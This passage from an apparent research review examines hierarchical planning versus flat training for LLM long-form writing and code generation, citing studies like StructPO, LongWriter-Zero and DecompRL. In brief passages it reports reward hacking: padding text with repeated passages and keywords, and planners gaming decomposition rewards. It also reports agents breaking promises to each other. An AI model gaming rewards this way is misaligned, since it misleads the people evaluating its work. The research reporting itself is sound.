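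Some researchers have responded by splitting up the checking. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) notes that even people who have read a book struggle to judge its fine details consistently. Its method has a model write summaries that answer particular questions, then checks each one against the relevant chunk of about 4,000 tokens. The results agreed with expert judgements over 90% of the time, at as little as one twenty-fifth of the cost. But this works only for questions that a single chunk can answer, so it would not reveal whether a summary had missed a love affair that develops over the whole novel.

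## Does splitting the work help models write long texts?

Unlike the book project, systems that write long texts usually have a high-level policy, which produces an outline for a writer to follow. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) traces this practice from story generators of 2018 and 2019 to systems of 2022 and 2023 that prompted language models to expand an outline in stages. Most of the later systems used hand-written prompts, so the high-level policy did not learn from how the text turned out.

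### Outlines without training

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had two models each write stories of about 10,000 words using five methods. One method generated the whole story in a single call. The other four planned first and then wrote in pieces, and they differed in what they told the model about the text it had already written. AI judges counted contradictions and rated the writing out of 10. In each cell below, the first number is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the second is for GPT-5.6 Luna.

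| Method | What the writer sees of the story so far | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | Everything | 9.3, 8.0 | 8.7, 9.2 |
| DOME | Facts retrieved from a database | 16.8, 11.4 | 4.9, 7.0 |
| StoryWriter | A compressed history | 11.8, 7.7 | 7.4, 8.4 |
| RollSum | A running summary | 9.2, 6.7 | 8.9, 9.2 |
| NSTAgent | Structured notes, plus a search tool | 6.4, 6.8 | 9.0, 9.3 |

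Two of the four systems that split the work produced worse writing than a single call, so an outline is not enough by itself. NSTAgent, Wan and Chen's own system, also keeps notes on each character's current situation, past events missing from the outline, and plot threads that are still unresolved. With GPT-5.6 Luna, even NSTAgent scored almost the same on quality as the single call.

The split systems had a clearer advantage in matching the requested length. In a single call, DeepSeek came within 20% of the target on only 21% of its first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 74%. NSTAgent checks the length of each chapter and requests a rewrite if it is too long or too short.

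A better outline may not lead to a much better text, either. Song compared seven ways of prompting a model and found that their rankings by outline quality and by text quality agreed only moderately. This is weak evidence, because the text ranking came from a small sample and the same model did the writing and judging. If the finding holds, training a planner on judgements of outlines alone would be risky.

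### Training the planner

*OUTLINEFORGE* (Bao, He and Yang, 2026) describes a planner that builds a scientific paper by editing its outline. The state is the current outline, which starts empty, and each action is one edit. A program carries out simple edits, such as moving or deleting a section, and a language model, acting as the low-level policy, makes edits that need new wording. The planner can go back and change any section, whereas the high-level policy in Yan and Lipton's essay only adds arguments.

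Bao and colleagues made training examples by damaging paragraphs from real papers, and the model learned which edits would repair them. They found that dismantling a complete paper took 200 to 300 edits in most fields, so they gave the planner budgets of 200 and 300 steps.

They tested the system on literature surveys and scored the citations for precision (how many of the cited works were correct), recall (how many of the correct works were cited) and F1, which combines the two. With GPT-4o-mini and 200 steps, precision was 0.61, compared with 0.35 for SurveyForge, which writes its outline in one pass. Recall was 0.26 for both. The F1 scores were 0.352 ± 0.083 and 0.285 ± 0.083, so their ranges overlap. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.249 and 0.243. The best F1 score came from a small fine-tuned model, Phi-3.8B, which scored 0.422 ± 0.117 after 200 steps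 and 0.381 ± 0.206 after 300. These margins are too wide to show whether extra editing helps.

Bao and colleagues also don't test the reinforcement learning in their paper's title. They describe rewards for scientific correctness, coherence and accurate citations, but report experiments only with fine-tuned and prompted models. GPT-4o judged the surveys' structure and density of information, and the scores it gave kept rising after the citations had levelled off, but human readers might not have noticed the improvement.

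Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, did train a planner by reinforcement learning. Their planner, a model with seven billion parameters, received information about a novel so far and a short synopsis of the next chapter, and wrote a detailed plan for that chapter. A frozen copy of the original model then wrote the chapter. The reward depended on how much the plan helped the frozen writer predict the chapter that the novelist had actually written:

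$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{perplexity with the plan}}{\text{perplexity without the plan}}\right)$$

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If a plan reduced it from 12 to 11.8, $I$ was about 1.7 and the reward was 0.9 out of a possible 1. Nobody had to judge the plan. The writer stayed fixed, so the reward reflected how well that writer could use each plan, much like current-execution feedback.

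People who worked in creative writing then compared chapters of about 1,500 words. They had an estimated 76.5% chance of preferring the trained planner's chapter to one written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance of preferring it to one from an untrained planner. Each estimate came from only 20 judgements, so the advantage over the untrained planner could easily be due to chance. In early tests, people almost always preferred the novelists' own chapters.

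Compared with writing without a plan, the trained planner did best on creativity and language, where it had about an 80% chance of being preferred. On plot the chance was only 53%, surprisingly low for a planner, though the synopsis had already settled the main events. For the essay about closing a town centre to cars, the planner would have to choose the arguments as well as fill in their details.

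### Rewarding each stage and the whole

A single policy can also write both the plan and the text, with a separate reward for each. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) did this for research paper introductions in *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning*. Their method, StructPO, divides an introduction into background, problem, method and contributions. The model writes a short outline and then the text for each section, which makes eight stages, separated by markers.

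A computer scores each stage against the paper's real introduction. An outline scores higher if it covers the same points in a similar number of sentences. A section of text scores higher if it has a similar meaning, is the right length and has no sentences that belong in another section. Another reward measures how well the whole introduction matches the original.

The model writes several attempts for each paper, and the training compares them. A stage's *advantage* is how far its score is above or below the average for that stage, in standard deviations. StructPO combines this with the advantage of the whole introduction:

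$$A_k = 0.3\,A_{\text{global}} + 0.7\,A_{\text{local},k}$$

Suppose one attempt is 0.5 standard deviations above average overall, but its background section is 1 standard deviation above average and its method section is 1 below. The background gets $0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85$, which encourages similar writing, and the method gets $0.15 - 0.7 = -0.55$, which discourages it. With a single reward for the whole text, both sections would get the same signal. During training, the model also revises its draft, and StructPO penalises any stage of the draft that the revision improves, which teaches the model to write the better version the first time.

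Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each one contributed. These are their composite scores for two small models:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating real introductions | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Standard method, one signal for the whole text | 79.3 | 83.4 |
| StructPO without separate stage advantages | 82.7 | 80.6 |
| StructPO without the global reward | 83.0 | 83.9 |
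| StructPO without the revision penalty | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| Full StructPO | 83.4 | 84.7 |

The full method had the highest composite score on both models, but that score consists largely of automatic measures similar to the ones StructPO trains on. An AI judge's ratings were more mixed. For factual consistency, the judge gave the smaller model 4.4 with StructPO and 2.3 with the standard method, but gave the larger model 4.6 with StructPO and 5.0 with the standard method.

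Removing the global reward made little difference, probably because the introductions were only about 500 words long and always had the same four sections in the same order. That order already provides much of the coherence. An essay with 12 arguments has no such template, so the global reward might matter more there.

Three language researchers compared introductions for 30 papers without knowing which model had written them. A larger version of StructPO beat GPT-5.1 by 16 papers to 14, which is close to a tie. People judged only the finished system, so the result doesn't show whether readers would prefer StructPO to the same model trained with one signal for the whole text.

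### Rewarding only the finished text

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a flat policy with 32 billion parameters to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words. They used three reward models:

- The length model estimates a suitable range for each request and gives full reward to texts within it. For a 3,000-word essay the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, so an essay of 2,000 words scores 2,000/2,700, or 0.74.
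- The writing model learned from people's choices between texts, and scores fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
- The format model checks that the output has the required parts and penalises repetition.

The training computes an advantage for each of the three scores and averages the advantages, so a score with a larger numerical range can't dominate the others.

Wu, Bai and colleagues trained one version of the model to write the text immediately and another to think first, which could include brainstorming, outlining and considering the audience. On their test of 100 writing requests, the first version's final Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) was 668 and the second's was 1,221. With a gap that size, the second version would normally win about 96% of direct comparisons. Extra training on books and articles before the reinforcement learning raised the rating to 1,447.

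The benefit of planning looks much smaller with a different judge. On WritingBench, where a model trained on human ratings scores texts out of 10, the version with planning scored 8.12 and the version without it scored 8.04. The Elo ratings came from Qwen2.5-72B, which the researchers had also turned into their writing reward model. The judge and the reward model may share preferences that planning helped the policy satisfy. Three human annotators preferred the final system to two larger models, but they did not compare the versions with and without planning.

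The policy also learned to exploit its rewards. It used stock openings, added impressive-sounding keywords and repeated passages with small changes to reach the target length. Extra checks reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

### Is a plan inside one policy a hierarchy?

LongWriter-Zero plans an essay before writing it. Like a high-level policy, the plan helps with exploration and divides the task into smaller pieces.

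LongWriter-Zero's training, however, treats the plan and the text as one long output. Nothing checks whether the third section carries out the third item in the plan, and the policy gets no separate reward for doing so. If a good plan leads to a bad essay, the training discourages both. Klissarov and colleagues view hierarchy as belonging to the learning algorithm, so by their definition LongWriter-Zero is flat. StructPO also uses a single policy, but it is closer to a hierarchy because its outlines and sections have their own rewards.

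A plan inside a flat policy may improve the writing, but it doesn't reduce how much a person has to read to give feedback on the result. The plan also stopped getting longer during training. Wu, Bai and colleagues suggest that a very detailed plan amounts to writing the text twice and takes up space the text needs.

A plan and a reward can also overlap. *Writer-R1* (2026) gives the model a rubric for the task before it starts writing, then uses the same rubric to calculate the reward. For example, "Estimate the cost of road repairs" could be both a sub-goal and a grading criterion, but the policy would still learn from a judgement of the whole essay.

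### Learning from comparisons of whole texts

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained smaller flat policies by comparing each complete text with a reference text written by a model. An AI judge gave 1 point for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each writing task began with an easy reference, usually about as good as the policy's own early work. When the policy beat that reference, a slightly better one replaced it.

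For a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average score on three writing tests from 82.2 to 84.5. Training the model to imitate the best references instead left it at 82.0. Increasing the difficulty gradually was important. On WritingBench, a policy trained against the best available references from the start scored 82.5, below the 83.7 it had scored before reinforcement learning, because its writing beat them too rarely for it to learn much.

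The judge agreed with people 75% of the time. In a separate test on 100 writing tasks, human annotators preferred the trained models to the best competing models trained by imitation. These results show that a flat policy can learn from judgements of texts far longer than the 300 steps in the car example, at least when an AI judges them. Current AI judges therefore don't fit a strict limit on feedback well, although the study did not measure how people's reliability changes with length.

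Lei and colleagues also tested LongWriter-Zero, which has 32 billion parameters. It averaged 76.7, well below their own seven-billion-parameter model. Much of the difference came from a creative-writing test, where LongWriter-Zero scored 61.1. Its high rating in one evaluation didn't carry over to every kind of writing or every judge.

### Comparing split and flat training at equal cost

None of these experiments compared separate high-level and low-level policies with a flat policy trained using the same resources. The closest is StructPO's comparison with the standard training method. Both methods started from the same model, but the standard one adds up the stage scores and applies the total to every word. The comparison therefore mostly tests whether it helps to apply each score to the stage it measures. It doesn't test separate policies, since one model wrote all eight stages under both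 methods.

Separate calls can also make a split system use many more tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared StructPO with AutoSurvey, which they adapted to plan and write introductions over several calls. AutoSurvey used about 20,200 tokens per introduction and StructPO about 5,500, mainly because AutoSurvey processed the same material again at each stage. In one example, AutoSurvey also introduced the paper's new dataset in the background section, before explaining the problem the dataset was meant to solve. However, AutoSurvey was not trained for this task, and separate policies trained for it might avoid such mistakes.

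Wu, Bai and colleagues' comparison has a different weakness. The version that planned probably used more computation for each text, because planning produces extra tokens. A fair test of hierarchy would give a flat policy the same computation budget, let it plan, and have people compare complete texts without knowing which policy wrote them.

### Judging coherence over many pages

Most of this evidence concerns fairly short texts. StructPO's introductions are about 500 words long and Gurung and Lapata's chapters about 1,500. Even in LongWriter-Zero's test, only 40% of the requests called for more than 2,000 words. These results are little evidence of whether a trained system could keep a long book consistent.

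In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) worked at that scale, but used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They summarised about 6,000 public-domain books at several levels of detail, then trained one model to work in the opposite direction, from a prompt to increasingly detailed plans and then to the book. They report that the model scored higher on writing quality than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they list consistency over long texts and closer adherence to the plan as problems to solve.

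A fixed outline can lead to contradictions in long texts because it can't include details that the writer invents later. If a character breaks her wrist in chapter four, the writer might have her play the piano in chapter six because the outline doesn't mention the injury. NSTAgent addresses this by updating its notes after every chapter. Wan and Chen found no noticeable decline in consistency or writing quality as NSTAgent's stories grew from 10,000 to 100,000 words, although they did not train the models.

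Wan and Chen had to change how they measured consistency at that length. When an AI judge read whole stories from an earlier version of the system, it found about 40% fewer contradictions per 10,000 words in stories of 50,000 words than in stories of 20,000, and about 40% fewer again at 100,000. This was because the judge missed more contradictions in longer stories, not because the writing had improved. They changed the judge's task to finding contradictions only in roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking that passage against everything before it.

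This makes the error counts easier to compare, but the judge, like a person, would still have to read about 90,000 words of context to assess the end of the longest stories. A low count also shows only that the ending doesn't contradict the earlier chapters, which can be true even if the chapters don't build towards anything.

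## Does splitting the work help models write programs?

A computer can often run a short program and check its output in a fraction of a second, so a system can try thousands of combinations of separately written parts. *Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to solve programming puzzles. A language model wrote a plan describing each function a program needed. A second model wrote several versions of every function, and the system tested combinations of them until one worked.

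Parsel solved 25.5% of a set of competition problems, compared with 14.5% for earlier systems that wrote whole programs. The plans alone don't explain the gain, because on a sample of 100 problems, the same model solved only 6% when it turned the plans directly into whole programs.

But the plans did limit what Parsel could solve. It solved five of ten problems when one of the researchers, an experienced competitive programmer, wrote the plans, and two when GPT-3 wrote them. Ten problems is a small sample, and the programmer had six hours and could revise a plan after seeing it fail. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that dividing the problem was a key bottleneck, but they used ready-made models and did not train one to divide problems better.

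### Twenty-five calls and 512 programs

Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *DecompRL*, added the training. Their high-level policy reads a problem and writes a plan that gives each function's name, its inputs and outputs, and a description of what it should do. The low-level policy then writes each function separately. It sees the problem and the plan, but not the code of the other functions. In symbols, the probability of a complete program is

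$$\Pr(\text{plan}) \times \Pr(f_1 \text{ given the plan}) \times \dots \times \Pr(f_n \text{ given the plan})$$

where $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the code for the $n$ functions. The code for each function depends only on the plan and the problem, so the plan has to contain everything the functions need to know about one another. The high-level policy also has to choose all its sub-goals at the start, whereas the one in Yan and Lipton's essay sees the draft before each new choice.

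Suppose the plan for the bank-statement program has three functions, which read the files, sort the payments and print the totals. One call to the model produces the plan, and 24 more produce eight versions of each function. Any version of one function can be combined with any version of the others, so these 25 calls give $8^3 = 512$ programs to test. In general, $n$ functions with $k$ versions each take $nk + 1$ calls and give $k^n$ programs. With eight versions each of six functions, the most functions that Decugis and colleagues allowed, 49 calls give 262,144 programs.

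Suppose a program needs three functions and the system has eight versions of each. If each version has a one in four chance of being right, independently of the rest, a single program works one time in 64. Eight programs written from start to finish would include a working one about 12% of the time. If the system can recombine the same amount of code, it needs only one right version of each function, and the chance rises to about 73%. But if the plan is wrong, or all eight versions of one function are wrong, all 512 possible programs fail.

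### How one test result trains many functions

A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all of a problem's hidden tests and 0 if it fails any. Training has to estimate from a limited number of programs which changes to the model would raise the average reward, and luck makes that estimate noisy. Recombination reduces the noise. With two functions, the variance of the reward has three parts: $V_1$ and $V_2$, which come from the quality of each function, and $V_{12}$, which comes from the particular pairing. If the system tests $k$ programs and uses each version once, the variance of the average reward is

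$$\frac{V_1 + V_2 + V_{12}}{k}$$

If it tests all $k^2$ pairings, the variance is

$$\frac{V_1 + V_2}{k} + \frac{V_{12}}{k^2}$$

This is never larger, and Decugis and colleagues prove the same for any number of functions. But only the pairing term shrinks faster, because there are still only $k$ versions of each function. In the example with three functions, testing all 512 programs estimates the pass rate about as precisely as testing 39 independently written programs, although the model has written only as much code as eight programs contain.

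The system also has to work out which functions deserve credit. Suppose 24 of the 512 programs pass, and all 24 contain the same version of the sorting function. Training compares the pass rate for all the programs, 4.7%, with the rate for those that lack this version, which is zero, and so strongly encourages the version. Another version of the sorting function appears in 64 programs, all of which fail. Leaving those out raises the pass rate to 5.4%, so training mildly discourages that version. The high-level policy writes eight plans for each problem, and training credits each plan by comparing the results with and without its programs.

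The comparison uses a score that lies between the average reward and the best one:

$$\text{score} = \beta \log\left(p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of programs that pass, and a smaller $\beta$ moves the score closer to the best reward. At $\beta = 0.07$, one of the settings in the paper, 24 passes out of 512 give a score of 0.79, while 512 passes give a score of 1. Finding the first few solutions to a problem therefore raises the score much more than making success reliable.

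### Training the two policies in turn

The two policies start as copies of one model. The system trains the high-level policy for 30,000 steps while the low-level policy stays fixed, and then does the reverse. If both learned at once, each would have to keep adapting to changes in the other, as the two levels of Nachum and colleagues' robot did. The low-level policy also produces far more training examples, up to 48 functions for every plan. When Decugis and colleagues trained both policies together on a 32-billion-parameter model, the outputs became much less varied, which is a serious problem because the method relies on variety.

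Hier-REGIME trains its low-level policies first, but DecompRL starts with planning. Starting with planning seems sensible given Parsel's bottleneck. In a test with a smaller model, leaving out the low-level training did not reduce the share of problems solved within ten attempts.

The high-level policy also learned to write plans with fewer functions. A plan with one function is just a request for the whole program, so the policy was gradually ceasing to split the work. Decugis and colleagues regard this as exploiting the reward, and when they tried a bonus for longer plans, the policy exploited that too. Alternatively, many of these problems may have been easier to solve without splitting them.

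### Worse with few tokens, better with many

In the main test, Decugis and colleagues compared DecompRL with several kinds of flat training, using the model Qwen 2.5 7B and LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. GRPO, the ordinary method, has the model write several whole programs for each problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. Pass@8 training rewards the model for solving a problem at least once in eight attempts. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one program passed the hidden tests.

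| Tokens per problem | GRPO | Pass@8 training | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 500,000 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

An attempt takes about 545 tokens with GRPO and 4,000 with DecompRL, which writes a plan and eight versions of every function. With 5,000 tokens, GRPO gets nine attempts and DecompRL gets one plan, which may be a bad one. With 100,000 tokens, GRPO gets about 183 programs. Many of them are similar, because GRPO makes single attempts more accurate but less varied. DecompRL gets 25 plans and tests up to 4,096 programs from each, or up to about 100,000 in total.

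The comparison therefore involves equal amounts of writing but very unequal amounts of testing. Testing also takes time. For 512 programs, DecompRL cut the time spent generating code from 2,100 seconds to 42, but running the programs took 11,878 seconds with either method, so the total time fell by only 15%. When many machines worked in parallel, the process was 1.3 to 3.6 times as fast, depending on the equipment.

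At 500,000 tokens, DecompRL's lead over pass@8 training is also a modest 2 percentage points, or about six of the 279 problems, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. A user without the hidden tests would still have to find the right program among thousands.

Decugis and colleagues present DecompRL as a tool for exploration, meant to find solutions to problems that the model almost never solves in one go. They say that ordinary training is more efficient when a model is already good at a task, and on the easy problems DecompRL did worse than the untrained model. They suggest using the solutions DecompRL finds to train a flat policy, but they have not tried this. Nachum, Tang and colleagues had success with a similar approach on most of their robot tasks.

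Splitting the work did not help without training. With about 4,000 tokens per problem, the untrained model solved 14% of problems when it wrote whole programs and 11% when it split them. Training raised the solve rate with splitting to 18%.

### Tests took the place of people

DecompRL's reward comes entirely from running complete programs against tests. No person judged the plans or functions, so the experiment does not test human feedback. Recombination would be impractical with human judges, because reading 512 programs at a minute each would take about eight and a half hours.

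The experiment gives some indirect evidence about whether correct functions combine into a correct program. Decugis and colleagues examined 20 plans that had produced at least one passing program. They checked the results against a simple rule that each version of a function is either right or wrong by itself, and a program passes if all its functions are right. The rule fitted 17 plans exactly. Across all 20, it predicted that 893 programs would pass, and 859 of them did.

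If this held more widely, a person could judge 24 functions instead of 512 programs, which is the kind of reduction Yan and Lipton hope for. But the rule counted a version of a function as right if it appeared in any passing program. A person would have to decide whether a version was right from its code and description, and would sometimes be wrong. The sample also left out every plan whose functions never worked together.

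People's judgments of a plan might also differ from the test results. For example, the trained policy wrote a plan for finding the smallest number that is at least as large as a given number and has only 1s in binary. The plan listed six functions, including one with no apparent use and another described as a placeholder for "any additional logic". Programs built from this plan passed the tests, but many readers would have rejected the plan.

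### Functions that share data

Functions in a puzzle mostly take an input and return an output. In larger programs, many functions read and change the same stored data, called shared *state*, so they must all use the same format for it. Parsel had trouble with this even when converting a decimal number to binary. Its plans often relied on one function changing a number held in another, which does not work in Python. GPT-4 solved the problem when it wrote the whole program. DecompRL instructs the high-level policy to describe any shared state and pass it explicitly between functions, which is easy in a puzzle but much harder in a program with hundreds of functions.

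In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each write half the functions of a Python class, a unit of code whose functions share stored data. With full descriptions of every function, the combined code passed 58% of the tests, compared with 89% when one copy wrote everything. With only the functions' names, inputs and outputs, the figures were 25% and 56%. Better descriptions raised both scores by a similar amount, so they did not close the gap.

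The set-up made conflict between the two copies likely. Chacón Sartori told one to store data as lists and the other to use dictionaries. Neither could see the code that sets up the data, though the single writer could. When everyone could see that code, the gap with full descriptions fell from about 30 points to 18. It might be smaller still without the opposing instructions.

A third copy that merged the two halves, using the full descriptions, brought the result back to 89%. A list of the conflicts between the halves did not help. But the merging copy could rewrite any of the code, so it may have come close to writing the class itself.

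### Interfaces that have to change

DecompRL's low-level policy has no way to get the plan changed. If a function that sorts payments turns out to need the account holder's country, but the plan doesn't provide it, the policy has to write the function without it. Human programmers would agree on a new interface, changing what one piece of code passes to another.

Splitting a program between two agents can lower the success rate even when they can talk to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents different features to add to the same software library. The features were compatible but affected overlapping code, and the agents could exchange messages at any time. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features. The messages reduced conflicting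 edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents sometimes ignored agreements about where their code would meet, or broke explicit promises. Neither agent was in charge, so the experiment resembles two low-level policies without a high-level one.

### Splitting whole repositories

Current coding products put one agent in charge. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, studied an orchestrator that could hand out work to sub-agents, give them more when they reported back, and change the plan along the way. The task was to build an entire program or library, and hidden tests measured the result. For one set of tasks, ProgramBench, the agents could also run the original program and compare its output with that of their own program.

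On 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks, using sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the model, but cost about three times as much as using a single agent. More than half of the largest gain came from one task. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

The gains were larger on hard tasks, but much of the benefit seems to have come from extra checking. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent passed 56.4% of the tests on 16 hard tasks, and sub-agents added 8.8 points at nearly four times the cost. Adding one sentence that told the single agent to try out the original program thoroughly before starting raised its score by 6.7 points at 1.5 times the cost. The 6.7-point average depends heavily on a few tasks, since the median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for sub-agents. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed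 73.5% and sub-agents added only 2.8 points.

Splitting the work did change how the agents organised the code. In a much longer run on a program that displays differences between files, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file. The orchestrator and its sub-agents wrote 22 files and scored clearly higher, even at equal cost. However, this compares only one run of each setup, and the orchestrator was told to divide the work into modules. Giving a single agent the same instructions raised its score by at most a quarter of the difference.

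The worst failures happened where the parts had to work together. In a compiler, the orchestrator added a check that wrongly rejected any program with an import line. It then ran 27 tests but missed the error because they all used one-line programs. In an interpreter for the language Lua, the orchestrator wrote the core and gave nine libraries to sub-agents. An agent working alone passed 76 tests that this version failed, and 69 of those needed the libraries to use a core feature that no agent had provided. A person who compared each library with its own description could have approved all nine.

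*An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (2026) also reports discouraging results for systems that plan a large project and then carry out the tasks. On large projects, the systems wrote far less code than the original developers had, even with repeated checks and repairs. However, some of the missing code was workarounds that had built up over the years, so a smaller program was not always worse.

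The agents in these repository studies worked from instructions and had no training for their roles. Training an orchestrator together with its sub-agents might prevent some of these failures.

### What people notice when they review code

Tests also miss qualities that matter to the people who maintain a program. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) written by people with those written by AI agents. The agents' changes contained significantly more redundant code, although traditional measures of code quality showed little difference. Writing functions separately could increase this redundancy, because no writer can see what the others have written.

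Evidence on later defects is more reassuring. In a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers followed AI-written pull requests with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other pull requests. But they also followed the AI-written ones with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The study could not link fixes to the code that needed them.

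Reviewers trust AI-written code less than human-written code, even after it has passed its tests. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents in the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept an AI's version without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. The survey asked about types of change, so the answers may partly reflect a general distrust of AI.

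The most direct evidence on reviewing code in parts is an older study, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018). In it, 28 developers and students reviewed two changes to a simple game, a reorganisation of existing code and a new feature. Half saw both changes in one pull request and half saw them in two. Those with separate requests raised fewer false alarms, but they did not find more defects or understand the purpose of the changes better. Reducing false alarms would be useful in training, where each one would discourage sound code. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in finding defects. It also divided the code by purpose into just two parts, which is much coarser than one function at a time.

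In practice, people review little of what agents write. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub and found that 61% had no review. Of those with a review, 59% were reviewed only by AI and 10% only by people. In projects with both AI-written and human-written requests, the AI-written ones were slightly more likely to be reviewed, but only 8% of those reviewed were reviewed by people alone, compared with 25% for human-written requests.

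Some researchers are trying to direct reviewers' limited attention to where it matters most. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes an agent that ranks the regions of a large change by how much they need close review. *Rasoi* (2026) shows developers a diagram of how an agent's edit changed the structure of a codebase. Participants used it to see how the edited modules related to the rest of the code, and some noticed side effects in parts they had not realised were involved. Such a diagram could let people give high-level feedback on a program without reading all of it. However, neither project used reviewers' judgements to train the agent that wrote the code.

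## How does a verdict on the whole train the parts?

When the only feedback on the car essay is a single score, training reinforces even a muddled passage if the score is high and discourages even a good plan if it is low.

This evens out over many essays because muddled passages lower the score on average, but the number of essays needed may be very large. If the 12 passages vary in quality independently and by the same amount, each accounts for only a twelfth of the variation in the score. Zhang (2026) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that the problem gets worse as a team of models takes more steps. Academic researchers mostly test their methods on runs of 10 to 100 steps, but the Chinese company Moonshot announced on its Kimi website that its Agent Swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 steps.

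Scoring only the finished result also gives up the short judgements that Yan and Lipton wanted. But for many tasks a computer can check the final answer with little computation, while nobody has a good way to score the steps. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to turn a single verdict into separate training signals for the plan and its execution.

### Freezing the sub-agents

The simplest way is to train only the orchestrator, the policy that assigns the subtasks. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes this approach in Agent Swarm. The orchestrator learns whether to split a task, what subtasks to create and when to run them in parallel. The sub-agents are copies of the model saved earlier in training, and their weights stay fixed.

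Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. Some sub-agents may do badly when the final answer is right, or well when it is wrong, so the result is a poor guide to which ones to change. Training the sub-agents and orchestrator together can also be unstable. With the sub-agents frozen, the orchestrator can treat their replies as outside information, much like search results. To save computation, Moonshot started with small sub-agents and switched to larger ones later.

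The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the final result. The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". But the orchestrator could earn that reward by creating dozens of sub-agents with pointless jobs, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for subtasks that sub-agents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that by the end of training only the final result counts.

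The $r_{\text{finish}}$ term resembles Yan and Lipton's bonus for reaching a goal, but it goes to the orchestrator instead of the lower level. It trains the orchestrator to set sub-goals that its sub-agents can reach, whereas Yan and Lipton assume that the sub-goals are reachable. It could also encourage sub-goals that are too easy, which is a good reason to phase it out.

Moonshot also limits how long a run can take, counting only the slowest sub-agent in each group:

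$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by sub-agent $i$. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step handing out three subtasks that take 10, 12 and 38 steps. That stage counts as 39 critical steps. Dividing the same 60 steps evenly among the three sub-agents would reduce the count to 21, but adding a fourth sub-agent with nothing useful to do would not reduce it. The training tasks also favoured splitting, because many required searches too broad for one agent to finish within its limits, though the prompts never told the orchestrator to use sub-agents.

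On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent scored 60.6%. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many pieces of information, the scores were 79.0% and 72.7%, and the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast. But a single agent that discarded old material as it worked scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, so much of the swarm's advantage there may come from keeping each model's input short. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the orchestrator's training contributed.

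Freezing the sub-agents makes credit assignment easier because the verdict then trains only the high-level policy. In the essay, a frozen low-level policy that explains traffic modelling badly would never improve, and the high-level policy could only learn to avoid arguments that need traffic modelling.

### Trying the same plan more than once

If a plan fails once, the plan or its execution could be at fault. Carrying out the same plan several times helps to separate the two, and Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, base their training on this. The system draws up several plans for each task and carries out each one several times. Writing $Q_{j,l}$ for the result of attempt $l$ at plan $j$, $\bar{Q}_j$ for that plan's average and $\bar{Q}$ for the average over all the plans, the two learning signals are

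$$A^{\text{plan}}_j = \bar{Q}_j - \bar{Q} \qquad A^{\text{execution}}_{j,l} = Q_{j,l} - \bar{Q}_j$$

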